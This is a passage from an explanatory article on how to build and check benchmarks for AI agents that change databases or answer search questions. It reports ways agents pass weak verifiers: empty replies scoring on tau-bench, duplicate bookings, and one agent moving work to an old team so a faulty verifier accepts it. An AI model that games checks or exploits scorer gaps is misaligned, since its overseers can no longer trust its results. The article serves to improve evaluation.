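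A builder can test whether a model can reason from the evidence by supplying that evidence directly. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took the 34 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had missed with search, switched off its tools and gave it the supporting documents. It answered 32 correctly, including all 12 from BrowseComp-Plus, so it could reason from the evidence once someone had selected it. The experiment doesn't show whether the original runs had failed to retrieve those documents or had retrieved them among too many others. Comparing the documents with each run's search record would show which had happened.

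## Tasks in which the agent changes something

When an agent books a flight, edits a record or sends a message rather than only answering a question, the judge has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Each condition is a statement about the database, website or file when the agent stops. The builder stores a required value or a required change instead of a sub-answer. A required value might be the passenger's name, and a required change might be one more booking than before.

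Some conditions depend only on the final state *S*₁. Others compare it with the starting state *S*₀, because nobody can tell from *S*₁ alone whether the agent deleted something. The judge therefore needs a copy of both.

### One booking request as five tests

Suppose Ingrid Moe has an account with a travel company. It lists two passengers, Ingrid and her father Olav, and holds one booking, a trip to Rome in June. She writes to an agent: "Book my father on a direct flight from Oslo to Bergen on the morning of 14 May 2027, for no more than €120." The builder could turn this into five tests:

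| Test | What the judge reads | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| One new booking | The bookings in *S*₀ and *S*₁ | Exactly one added |
| Right flight | The new booking's flight | Direct, Oslo to Bergen, leaving before noon on 14 May 2027 |
| Right passenger | The new booking's passenger number | Olav's |
| Price limit | The total charged for the new booking | €120 or less |
| Nothing else altered | Every other record in *S*₀ and *S*₁ | Identical, apart from one seat fewer on the flight, one payment and one confirmation email |

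As with the YouTube comment, the flight, passenger and price tests all check the same record, so an agent can't pass by booking Olav on the wrong flight and Ingrid on the right one. The price test checks the total charged because an agent might choose a €110 fare and add an €18 seat reservation.

*EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, separates its checks in a similar way: the target state is correct, the agent committed the change exactly once, nothing else changed, the agent carried on with the rest of the work, and its final report is true.

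### Testing what must not change

Suppose the travel site is slow, and the agent submits the booking twice. A judge that checks only for a booking with the right flight, passenger and price will pass the run, although Ingrid has paid for two seats. Software engineers call the requested result the postcondition, and they call the requirement to leave everything else unchanged the frame condition.

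*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) identifies this gap in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. One task is to send payment requests to the colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and use the recipient to match each new request to an expected share. They don't count the requests, so an agent that sends a duplicate still passes.

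Abrich took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last action that writes data. Of the altered runs, 39 still passed the tests. In 33 of these, the app recorded no additional write, so the repeat was probably harmless. The other six created a duplicate, either a second payment request or the same song twice in a queue. An added test that counts new records rejected all six and still passed the correct runs.

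In WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, Abrich set up 36 runs that filled in a form correctly but also filled in a field the task didn't mention. When the verifier, the program that judges each run, ran only once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36. WorkArena does check for extra fields, but it keeps the record for that check in the web page, and the record is lost when submitting the form loads a new page.

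Both verifiers were good at catching missing or incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 runs with a planted omission or wrong value, and in the other nine the alteration was harmless because the form's default value was already right. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the verifiers' code, so these results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make the mistakes the verifiers miss. Agents do repeat writes, though. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed, nine of them on a test that requires exactly one request.

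### More than one right ending

Comparing the whole final database with a stored one catches every unwanted change at once. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced a rule of this kind. The reward is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

where *r*(action) is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and *r*(output) is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text, such as an amount of money. Either factor is otherwise 0.

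An exact comparison rejects any valid ending the builder didn't store. If two morning flights to Bergen cost €95 and €110, Ingrid's request has two valid endings. The five tests accept both, but if the stored database has Olav on the cheaper flight, an exact comparison fails an agent that books the other. An exact comparison also has to ignore details that can differ between correct runs, such as the booking time.

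The builder can store both endings, use tests like the five above, or change the request to "the cheapest flight". Yao and colleagues took the last approach, writing each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is possible. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and if she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves the most money. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task that agents rarely or never solved.

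Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *E-Bench* for 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. A language model with full access to a copy of the database invents a task and carries it out, and a program saves the difference between the database before and after. Three other model runs then attempt the task with the same access, and the task is kept only if at least two of them produce matching changes. As with solvers of questions, their agreement is only weak evidence that no other final state is valid.

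Agents taking the benchmark can use only the product's ordinary tools. An average task requires 25 changes to database rows, and the agent fails the task if even one row is wrong. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of its attempts but solved only 58.8% of the tasks on all three tries.

### When doing nothing passes

If every morning flight costs more than €120, the agent should book nothing, so *S*₁ should equal *S*₀. An agent that ignores the request also leaves the database unchanged, so a judge that checks only the database will pass it.

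*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often in τ-bench. Its airline tasks include many impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with roughly 35% for an agent running GPT-4o. Such an agent could pass 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed an empty run through the official scorer and counted five passes among the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%.

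Checking the reply helps only if the check is strict. In WebArena, a benchmark built on private copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, the model that judged tasks whose correct answer was "N/A" accepted an empty reply. Some τ-bench tasks accept replies that contain far too much. For these tasks, the scorer only checks that the agent's messages contain certain text, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail ones.

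For the impossible version of Ingrid's request, the judge should require both a message that no suitable flight exists and a record that the agent searched for flights on that date. A builder can also run a do-nothing agent on every task before release, which takes almost no effort. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since revised the airline, retail and telecom tasks in response to outside audits, including one by Amazon.

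### Order and permission

Suppose Ingrid adds, "Check with me before you pay." One agent asks, waits for her answer and then pays. Another pays first and then asks whether the flight is all right. If she says yes to both, the two runs end with the same database. To tell them apart, the judge has to read the record of the run and confirm that her approval came before the payment. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that under their own rule, an agent can break the shop's policy by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks.

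Order matters for a similar reason when an agent moves a booking to another flight. Cancelling the old flight before booking the new one usually ends well, but if the new flight sells out in between, the traveller has no seat. The builder should test the order only if the request or a written policy requires it. A test that merely copies the order of the builder's own solution will fail agents that completed the task in another acceptable order.

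A tool can itself refuse a forbidden action, but the builder has to check that it does. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions and confirmed seven defects. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, the description of a tool that adds mobile data says the customer's line must be active. Someone had disabled the code that checks this, so the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

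Bellibatlu and colleagues then constructed 1,120 runs that refuel a suspended line. The benchmark rewarded all of them, but once the researchers repaired the tool, it failed them. The experiment shows that comparing end states can't reveal an error in the tool that produces them. It doesn't show that published scores are wrong, because none of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the fault.

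### State, reply or tool calls

A judge can read the final state, the agent's reply or the sequence of tool calls, and each one reveals different mistakes:

| What the judge reads | A mistake it reveals | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Two bookings instead of one | Payment before approval |
| Reply | Ingrid receives the wrong departure time | "Your flight is booked" when no booking exists |
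| Tool calls | Payment before approval | A call that reports success but changes nothing |

The last mistake in the table occurs in MedAgentBench, which asks agents to enter orders and notes in a simulated patient record. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the tool responds to every accepted entry with a message that it "executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. Graders can't compare the patient's record before and after, so the score measures whether the agent sent the right request.

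The original WebArena benchmark checks the website's state, the agent's reply or the final web address. Its revision, WebArena Verified, which has 812 tasks according to *Web$hell* (2026), checks the reply and the browser's network requests. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared this method with custom checks in the original style and found that the custom checks wrongly passed some runs with formatting errors or invented information.

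A network check may require one particular browser request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested a system that couldn't use all of these checks, so for most tasks the evaluation combined WebArena's original state and reply checks with the revised wording. State and reply checks are the better default for a task like Ingrid's, since she doesn't care which buttons the agent pressed. For each task, *τ²-Bench* lets the builder choose from checks on the state, the information given to the user and the actions taken, as well as checks written in ordinary language.

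Strict checks also mark some successful runs as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Abrich, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and reports that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers change a failure to a success only when the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements. They prefer the state of the website to screenshots and never let the agent's own account override what they observe.

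All state checks need a starting state that the builder can restore. AppWorld and τ-bench run on simulated databases, which are easy to restore. MCP-Universe connects agents to real services, which Zheng and colleagues point out are realistic but hard to reset, so it is awkward to repeat tests of actions that change data. Websites can also change. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks they examined in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, so an agent could complete a task correctly and still be marked as failing.

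### Verifiers written by models

Writing five tests for each of several hundred tasks is slow, so builders may want a model to write them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 tasks and had each model write a program to judge solutions. They then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

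The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. On tasks that depend on the final state or a record of the interaction, they accepted an average of 28% of valid solutions. In the runs that Yin and colleagues analysed, most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. One program for a banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless lookup that was missing from its list of permitted tools. The model that wrote the program had never confirmed that it would pass a complete correct run.

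The benchmarks' own human-written verifiers also had errors, which led Yin and colleagues to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks. A single bug that counted skipped tests as passes accounted for 35 of the 45.

A program that works once may also fail on the next input. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) studies tool-evolving agents, which write software tools during one task and keep them for later ones. Its benchmark has 99 tasks, but agents are scored only on the 51 with a deterministic verifier, a program that always gives the same verdict on the same output. Plausible answers to the other 48 tasks receive no credit.

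When the tools were tested separately, 215 of the 222 (96.8%) written by agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, gave no correct result on inputs the agents hadn't seen. Tools written by people passed all 16 sets of tests, so the tests could be passed. Yet the agents had completed about a third of the verified tasks. Code that an agent leaves behind is part of the final state and needs its own tests.

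*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had more success with reusable verifiers. Its 97 tasks use replicas of four web services, and each verifier reads the state before and after the agent's work. One task asks the agent to assign a garden plot to someone without changing the plot's status, which is "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in a changed version. One verifier compared the states before and after the agent's work and judged both versions correctly. Another had stored the word "Active", so in the changed version it rejected agents that left the status alone and accepted those that altered it. A verifier for Ingrid's request could fail in the same way if it stored the Rome booking instead of reading it from *S*₀.

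Such mistakes were uncommon. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote 96 programs for 48 tasks. Flash wrote 89 programs that judged every original outcome correctly, and 83 of them remained fully correct when the required values changed. Pro wrote 83 such programs, and 80 remained fully correct. The models were instructed to read changeable values from the starting state, which may explain much of the difference from Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's result.

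Ning and colleagues also compared programs written by Flash with Flash acting as a judge that investigates each result afresh. On tasks about collections of items, the programs wrongly accepted 3.5% of failed results, while the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of correct results, while the judge accepted 98.6%. A program took a median of 0.58 seconds per check, and the judge took 20.69 seconds. The savings from using a program made up for the effort of writing it after about a dozen uses.

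Finally, they let the programs control when an agent could deliver its work. When the program had made no errors on the changed data, agents delivered correct results from both saved starting points in 32 of 33 cases, compared with only one of 11 when it had made errors. From the unfinished starting points, agents delivered correct work in 33 of 44 cases under the programs' control, and in 42 of 44 when they were instead told to keep checking and preserve what they had finished. In one run, a program that had stored the identity of an old team rejected a correct assignment for that reason. The agent responded by moving two pieces of work to the old team, and the program accepted the result.

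## How far checkable questions resemble real requests

The tests described so far can show that an agent met every condition in a question or task, but not that anyone would have asked for it. A realistic benchmark meets three requirements:

- People would ask its questions.
- Answering them takes the same kind of work as answering real requests.
- Agents that score higher are more useful to the people who rely on them.

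Whether people would ask a question is separate from whether it tests the skills that real requests need. Hardly anyone needs to identify a YouTube video from its length and the wording of a comment, but an agent that does so has to search, read and compare, as it would for many real requests. People do ask for the capital of Norway, but a right answer is little evidence of how well an agent can search.

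### What people ask, and what they reward

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations from a website where visitors sent a prompt to two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the better reply. Only 19.3% of the prompts were requests for a fact, and the rest were for things like analysis, recommendations or guidance. The factual prompts averaged 17 words, compared with 103 for BrowseComp questions. People who visit a site for comparing AI models aren't typical users, but their prompts are probably closer to everyday requests than questions written by benchmark builders.

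The votes are a poor measure of usefulness. In a statistical model of the votes, citations that didn't support the claim beside them raised a reply's chances of winning almost as much as citations that did (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Longer replies also did better. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is natural, since only the user knows what they wanted. Still, a benchmark whose scores predicted these votes perfectly would partly be measuring a preference for long replies with many links.

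### The case for artificial questions

The argument for testing agents on questions nobody asks has three premises: finding an obscure fact takes general search skill, that skill carries over to real requests, and answers that are easy to check make comparisons between agents fair.

The first premise fails when a model can answer from memory or by guessing. *LiveBrowseComp* gave models four tries without tools at BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese set of questions similar to BrowseComp's, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of them correctly at least once. On BrowseComp, agents with search answered many questions in very few steps, as if they were confirming a guess. They answered far fewer that quickly when the questions depended on recent, little-known facts, although people found these questions no harder. So the premise is reasonable for facts that models can't have memorized, but weak for a set of questions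 that has been public since 2025.

The results in *LiveBrowseComp* also suggest that skill at one set of puzzles carries over to another. Across 11 models, the rank correlation was 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and the recent questions (1 would mean identical rankings). The paper concludes that older benchmarks don't reliably predict performance on new facts, but that seems too strong for 11 models. Most of the drop comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on the recent questions. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.92.

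Unlike these puzzles, though, real requests can leave out a detail the agent needs, and there the evidence for transfer is worse. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 210 questions, each describing a little-known thing using only attributes it shares with a better-known one. The agent can ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.73% correctly. When models received the missing details at the start, the best score was 71.50%. Over 15 months in which BrowseComp scores rose sevenfold, scores on these questions stayed between about 6% and 14%.

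The flat trend is partly due to how the questions were chosen. The builders revised any question that two of three strong models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking the user anything. This would lower the newest models' scores most. But forcing a model to ask questions before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%, so the models could use the user's replies but didn't seek them. Practice on fully specified questions gives an agent no reason to learn to ask.

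The third premise is right about marking, since two judges will rarely disagree about whether a reply names Nokia. A fair comparison also needs equal tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore gives every model the same commercial search engine. On BrowseComp-Plus, a better search tool raised GPT-5's score by 14 points. Even with equal tools, the comparison covers only what the questions require. Gupta and colleagues say single-answer questions make marking cheap and objective, but criticize them for rewarding an agent that finds one thing and stops, when many real tasks need a complete list.

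### Natural questions that a judge can still check

Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, in *MONACO*, tried to write questions that are both natural and slow to answer. MoNaCo has 1,315 of them, and they differ from the item about the YouTube video and from Gupta and colleagues' curated requests in both the asking and the work:

| Benchmark | What one question asks | Would anyone ask it? | Main work |
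|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMosaic-Bench | Which video has this length and this comment? | Hardly anyone | Finding one thing among millions |
| MoNaCo | Are left-wing parties in Europe more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader? | A political scientist might | Collecting and counting facts from 719 pages |
| DeepSearchQA | Which cities suit someone who is moving house, after four filters? | Many people have the need, but few would word it this way | Combining four sources |

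To get natural questions, the researchers asked 24 paid workers to imagine what a particular person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, would want to know. The questions average 14.5 words. To make the answers checkable, other workers broke each question into steps. For the question about parties, the steps would include listing the parties in each country and finding each one's leader. Workers then answered the simple steps using Wikipedia, and a program filtered, counted and compared their answers to produce the final one.

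This gives every question a stored reasoning chain, but it is expensive. The benchmark has 90,773 intermediate questions, 8,549 of which ask for lists. Workers earned $0.50 for a list and $0.20 for a single answer, so answering every intermediate question once costs about $20,700, or $16 per benchmark question, before any repeat checks. InfoSeek's automatic method produced questions for about a cent each.

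To test how natural MoNaCo's questions are, Wolfson and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 100 from each of eight other benchmarks and had 18 graduate students rate them without knowing their origin. The students judged whether an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based program had probably written each question. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the writer already knew the answer. The second rating is useful because people seldom look up what they already know, so a writer who knew the answer was more likely to be composing a puzzle than making a real request.

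The students attributed 20% of the MoNaCo questions to a program and 49% to an expert, compared with 7% and 13% for Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. On both measures, MoNaCo was closer to the benchmarks with natural questions than to the partly machine-generated ones. This evidence is limited because each question got only one rating, and all 18 students, who rated 50 questions each, worked in language processing or data management. A question can also look natural to a student without anyone having asked it. BrowseComp wasn't among the nine benchmarks, so Wolfson and colleagues didn't test their description of its questions as closer to trivia.

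The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o3, reached an F1 of 61.2% and answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and worked without web search, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Finding the pages was only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reached at most 58.7% even when given all the relevant pages.

Answers to natural questions also go out of date faster than answers to puzzles about the past. Wolfson and colleagues expect the answers to 34.1% of their questions to change every few years and another 16.1% to change every year. A benchmark builder can add a date to such a question, but people who ask about Europe's parties usually mean today's parties and don't say so.

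### Requests with something missing

People tend to leave out other details besides the date. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, recorded three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent for two weeks. They identified 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final wording added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample includes only questions that someone chose to reword, so it doesn't show how often requests in general are incomplete.

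The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. The agents' answers covered significantly less of what the full question required, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The share of sound citations rose by 0.45 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.14 for another, and neither change was statistically significant. A judge that checks only whether the evidence supports the answer would therefore miss that the agent had answered a different question.

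A question with one right answer can't be incomplete in this way. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this incompleteness formally. A problem has some variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target *Y*. The target is known if every combination of values that fits the rules and the known facts gives the same *Y*. A set of unknown variables is sufficient if learning their values would settle *Y*, whatever those values turned out to be. The size of the smallest sufficient set, *k*, measures how much is missing. Every question with a unique answer therefore has *k* = 0.

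The paper's example is a guessing game. The player knows that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers is enough to tell them all apart. A lucky player may need only one of these three facts, since only the shark has gills. According to the paper, identifying the penguin takes all three, but feathers alone would be enough.

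The MT-InfoSeek benchmark lets a model ask for one variable at a time. It records *final sufficiency*, meaning whether the information the model has gathered leaves only one possible answer. This applies the uniqueness requirement to a conversation instead of a question. Sufficiency is measured separately from correctness because a model can guess the right answer. On an older medical benchmark, a mid-sized model got 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete information alone. MT-InfoSeek counters this by using the same opening information with several different hidden answers, so that always guessing the most likely answer fails.

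Models usually noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing variables, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. When Huang and colleagues supplied all the missing values, the models solved the problems, so their weakness was in asking for the missing information. But the method needs a complete set of variables and rules, which a logic puzzle or a diagnostic flowchart has and a request for help with moving house doesn't.

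For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 211 multi-step web search questions, mostly in Chinese, and replaced identifying details with false ones or with ones that several candidates share. For example, a question might name a series of games instead of one edition. A simulated user has the missing clue and reveals it if the agent asks about the right thing. The answer is still checkable because the question and the hidden clues together have only one answer.

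Ten models averaged 28.6% accuracy on the ambiguous questions. When the instructions told them to watch for ambiguity and ask if necessary, the average rose to 33.7%. Their F1 for spotting ambiguities rose far more, from 45.3% to 64.9%. Spotting one ambiguity is often not enough, since 40% of the questions contain three and the agent has to resolve them all. Five of the models were also tested on versions without the ambiguity, and their accuracy was 26.8 to 40.2 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gain, from 40.8% to 81.0%.

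Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at the ambiguous steps. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of these steps, which is unsurprising when the user's clue points to the right candidate. Those that guessed at once got past 56.5%, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing got past 51.9%. More searching can turn up more candidates, but only the user knows which one they meant. The builders inserted these ambiguities and a model played the user, so the results don't show how agents would cope with real people, who may give vague or mistaken replies.

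### What verification filters out

Benchmark builders also drop realistic questions because they can't check the answers. Chen and colleagues, for example, dropped 42 map-distance questions from BrowseComp. People often want to know how far one place is from another, and an agent's score on the remaining questions doesn't measure whether it can find these distances.

Other filters remove what people are most likely to ask about. *LiveBrowseComp* excludes widely reported events because models absorb them quickly. It also excludes figures that are still changing, such as box-office totals and league standings. Gupta and colleagues keep only requests with a definitive answer fixed by a date or an unchanging source. Each rule is sensible, but together such rules leave little besides settled facts that few people have heard of.

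Some builders use more realistic requests even though the replies are harder to grade. *MiroEval* (2026) bases 65 of its 100 research tasks on patterns in real users' queries, rewritten to protect privacy. The replies are long reports, so a judge can't grade them by checking for a short stored answer. *CompareDR* (2026) uses an automatic evaluator to compare such reports, and its choices matched 69 of 80 human preferences (86%). In FINEVERIFY's check of verdicts on short answers, people disagreed with the judge once in 200. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because careful readers can prefer different reports, but they give an idea of how much certainty in grading a builder gives up.

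### One request in three versions

DeepSearchQA's request about moving house shows how a common need becomes a checkable question. The writer starts with cities where the average house price is below £200,000 in a 2023 index, keeps the five English ones with the most green space, then keeps the three of those with the highest employment, and finally excludes any with a clean air zone introduced before 2024. The writer names a source for every step except the last. Few people would choose a home this way, since a city ranked sixth for green space is excluded even if it has by far the highest employment.

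The same need can be put in at least three ways. The thresholds here are invented:

1. "I want to move to a cheaper English city with plenty of parks, where I could find work. Where should I look?"
2. "Which English cities had an average house price below £200,000 in Hometrack's 2023 index, at least 10% green space in Ordnance Survey's 2023 data, and at least 75% employment in the Office for National Statistics survey for 2022? List them all."
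3. "Which English city had an average house price of £170,000 to £175,000, 12% to 13% green space and 76% to 77% employment, according to those sources?"

The first version is the most realistic and the hardest to mark. "Cheaper", "plenty" and "find work" have no thresholds, and a good answer depends on the person's budget and occupation. A judge could check whether an agent's claims about Leeds are true, but not whether Leeds is the right answer.

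The second version is much easier to verify. Each condition now has a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source, so the builder can store a figure for every city. The question also has one complete set of answers, and the builder can prove the set is complete because the index covers only 65 cities. But the second version is less realistic. Someone thinking of moving probably doesn't know these sources and wouldn't reject a city with 9.9% green space. The agent also no longer has to find out what the person can afford or decide which figures matter, and it may never learn that the person is a nurse who needs a hospital nearby.

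The third version has a single answer, provided the builder has checked all the English cities in the index. The judge now has only one name to compare, but the conditions are no easier to check than before. The question also loses most of its remaining realism. Home buyers have an upper limit on price, but no reason to reject a city for being too cheap. The lower limit of £170,000 serves only to exclude other answers, which shows that the writer started from the answer. An agent can also stop at the first city that fits, so the question no longer tests whether it can compile a full list.

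A builder who needs a single answer could instead ask which city in the second version's list had the highest employment. That is at least something a person might want to know. But the figures come from a sample survey, so if the top two cities are a few tenths of a point apart, the city stored as the answer may rank first only by chance. The builder should choose thresholds that leave one city clearly ahead.

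The builder can also show the agent the first version and give the details of the second to a simulated user, as Tao and colleagues do with their clues. The agent has to ask about budget, parks and work before it searches, and the judge still has a complete set of conditions to compare with the reply. This restores the natural wording and some of the work of finding out what the user wants. But it assumes that the person has a figure in mind for each condition and only needs to be asked. Real people often don't know how much green space they want, or what they would give up for it, until they have seen what they can buy for £200,000.
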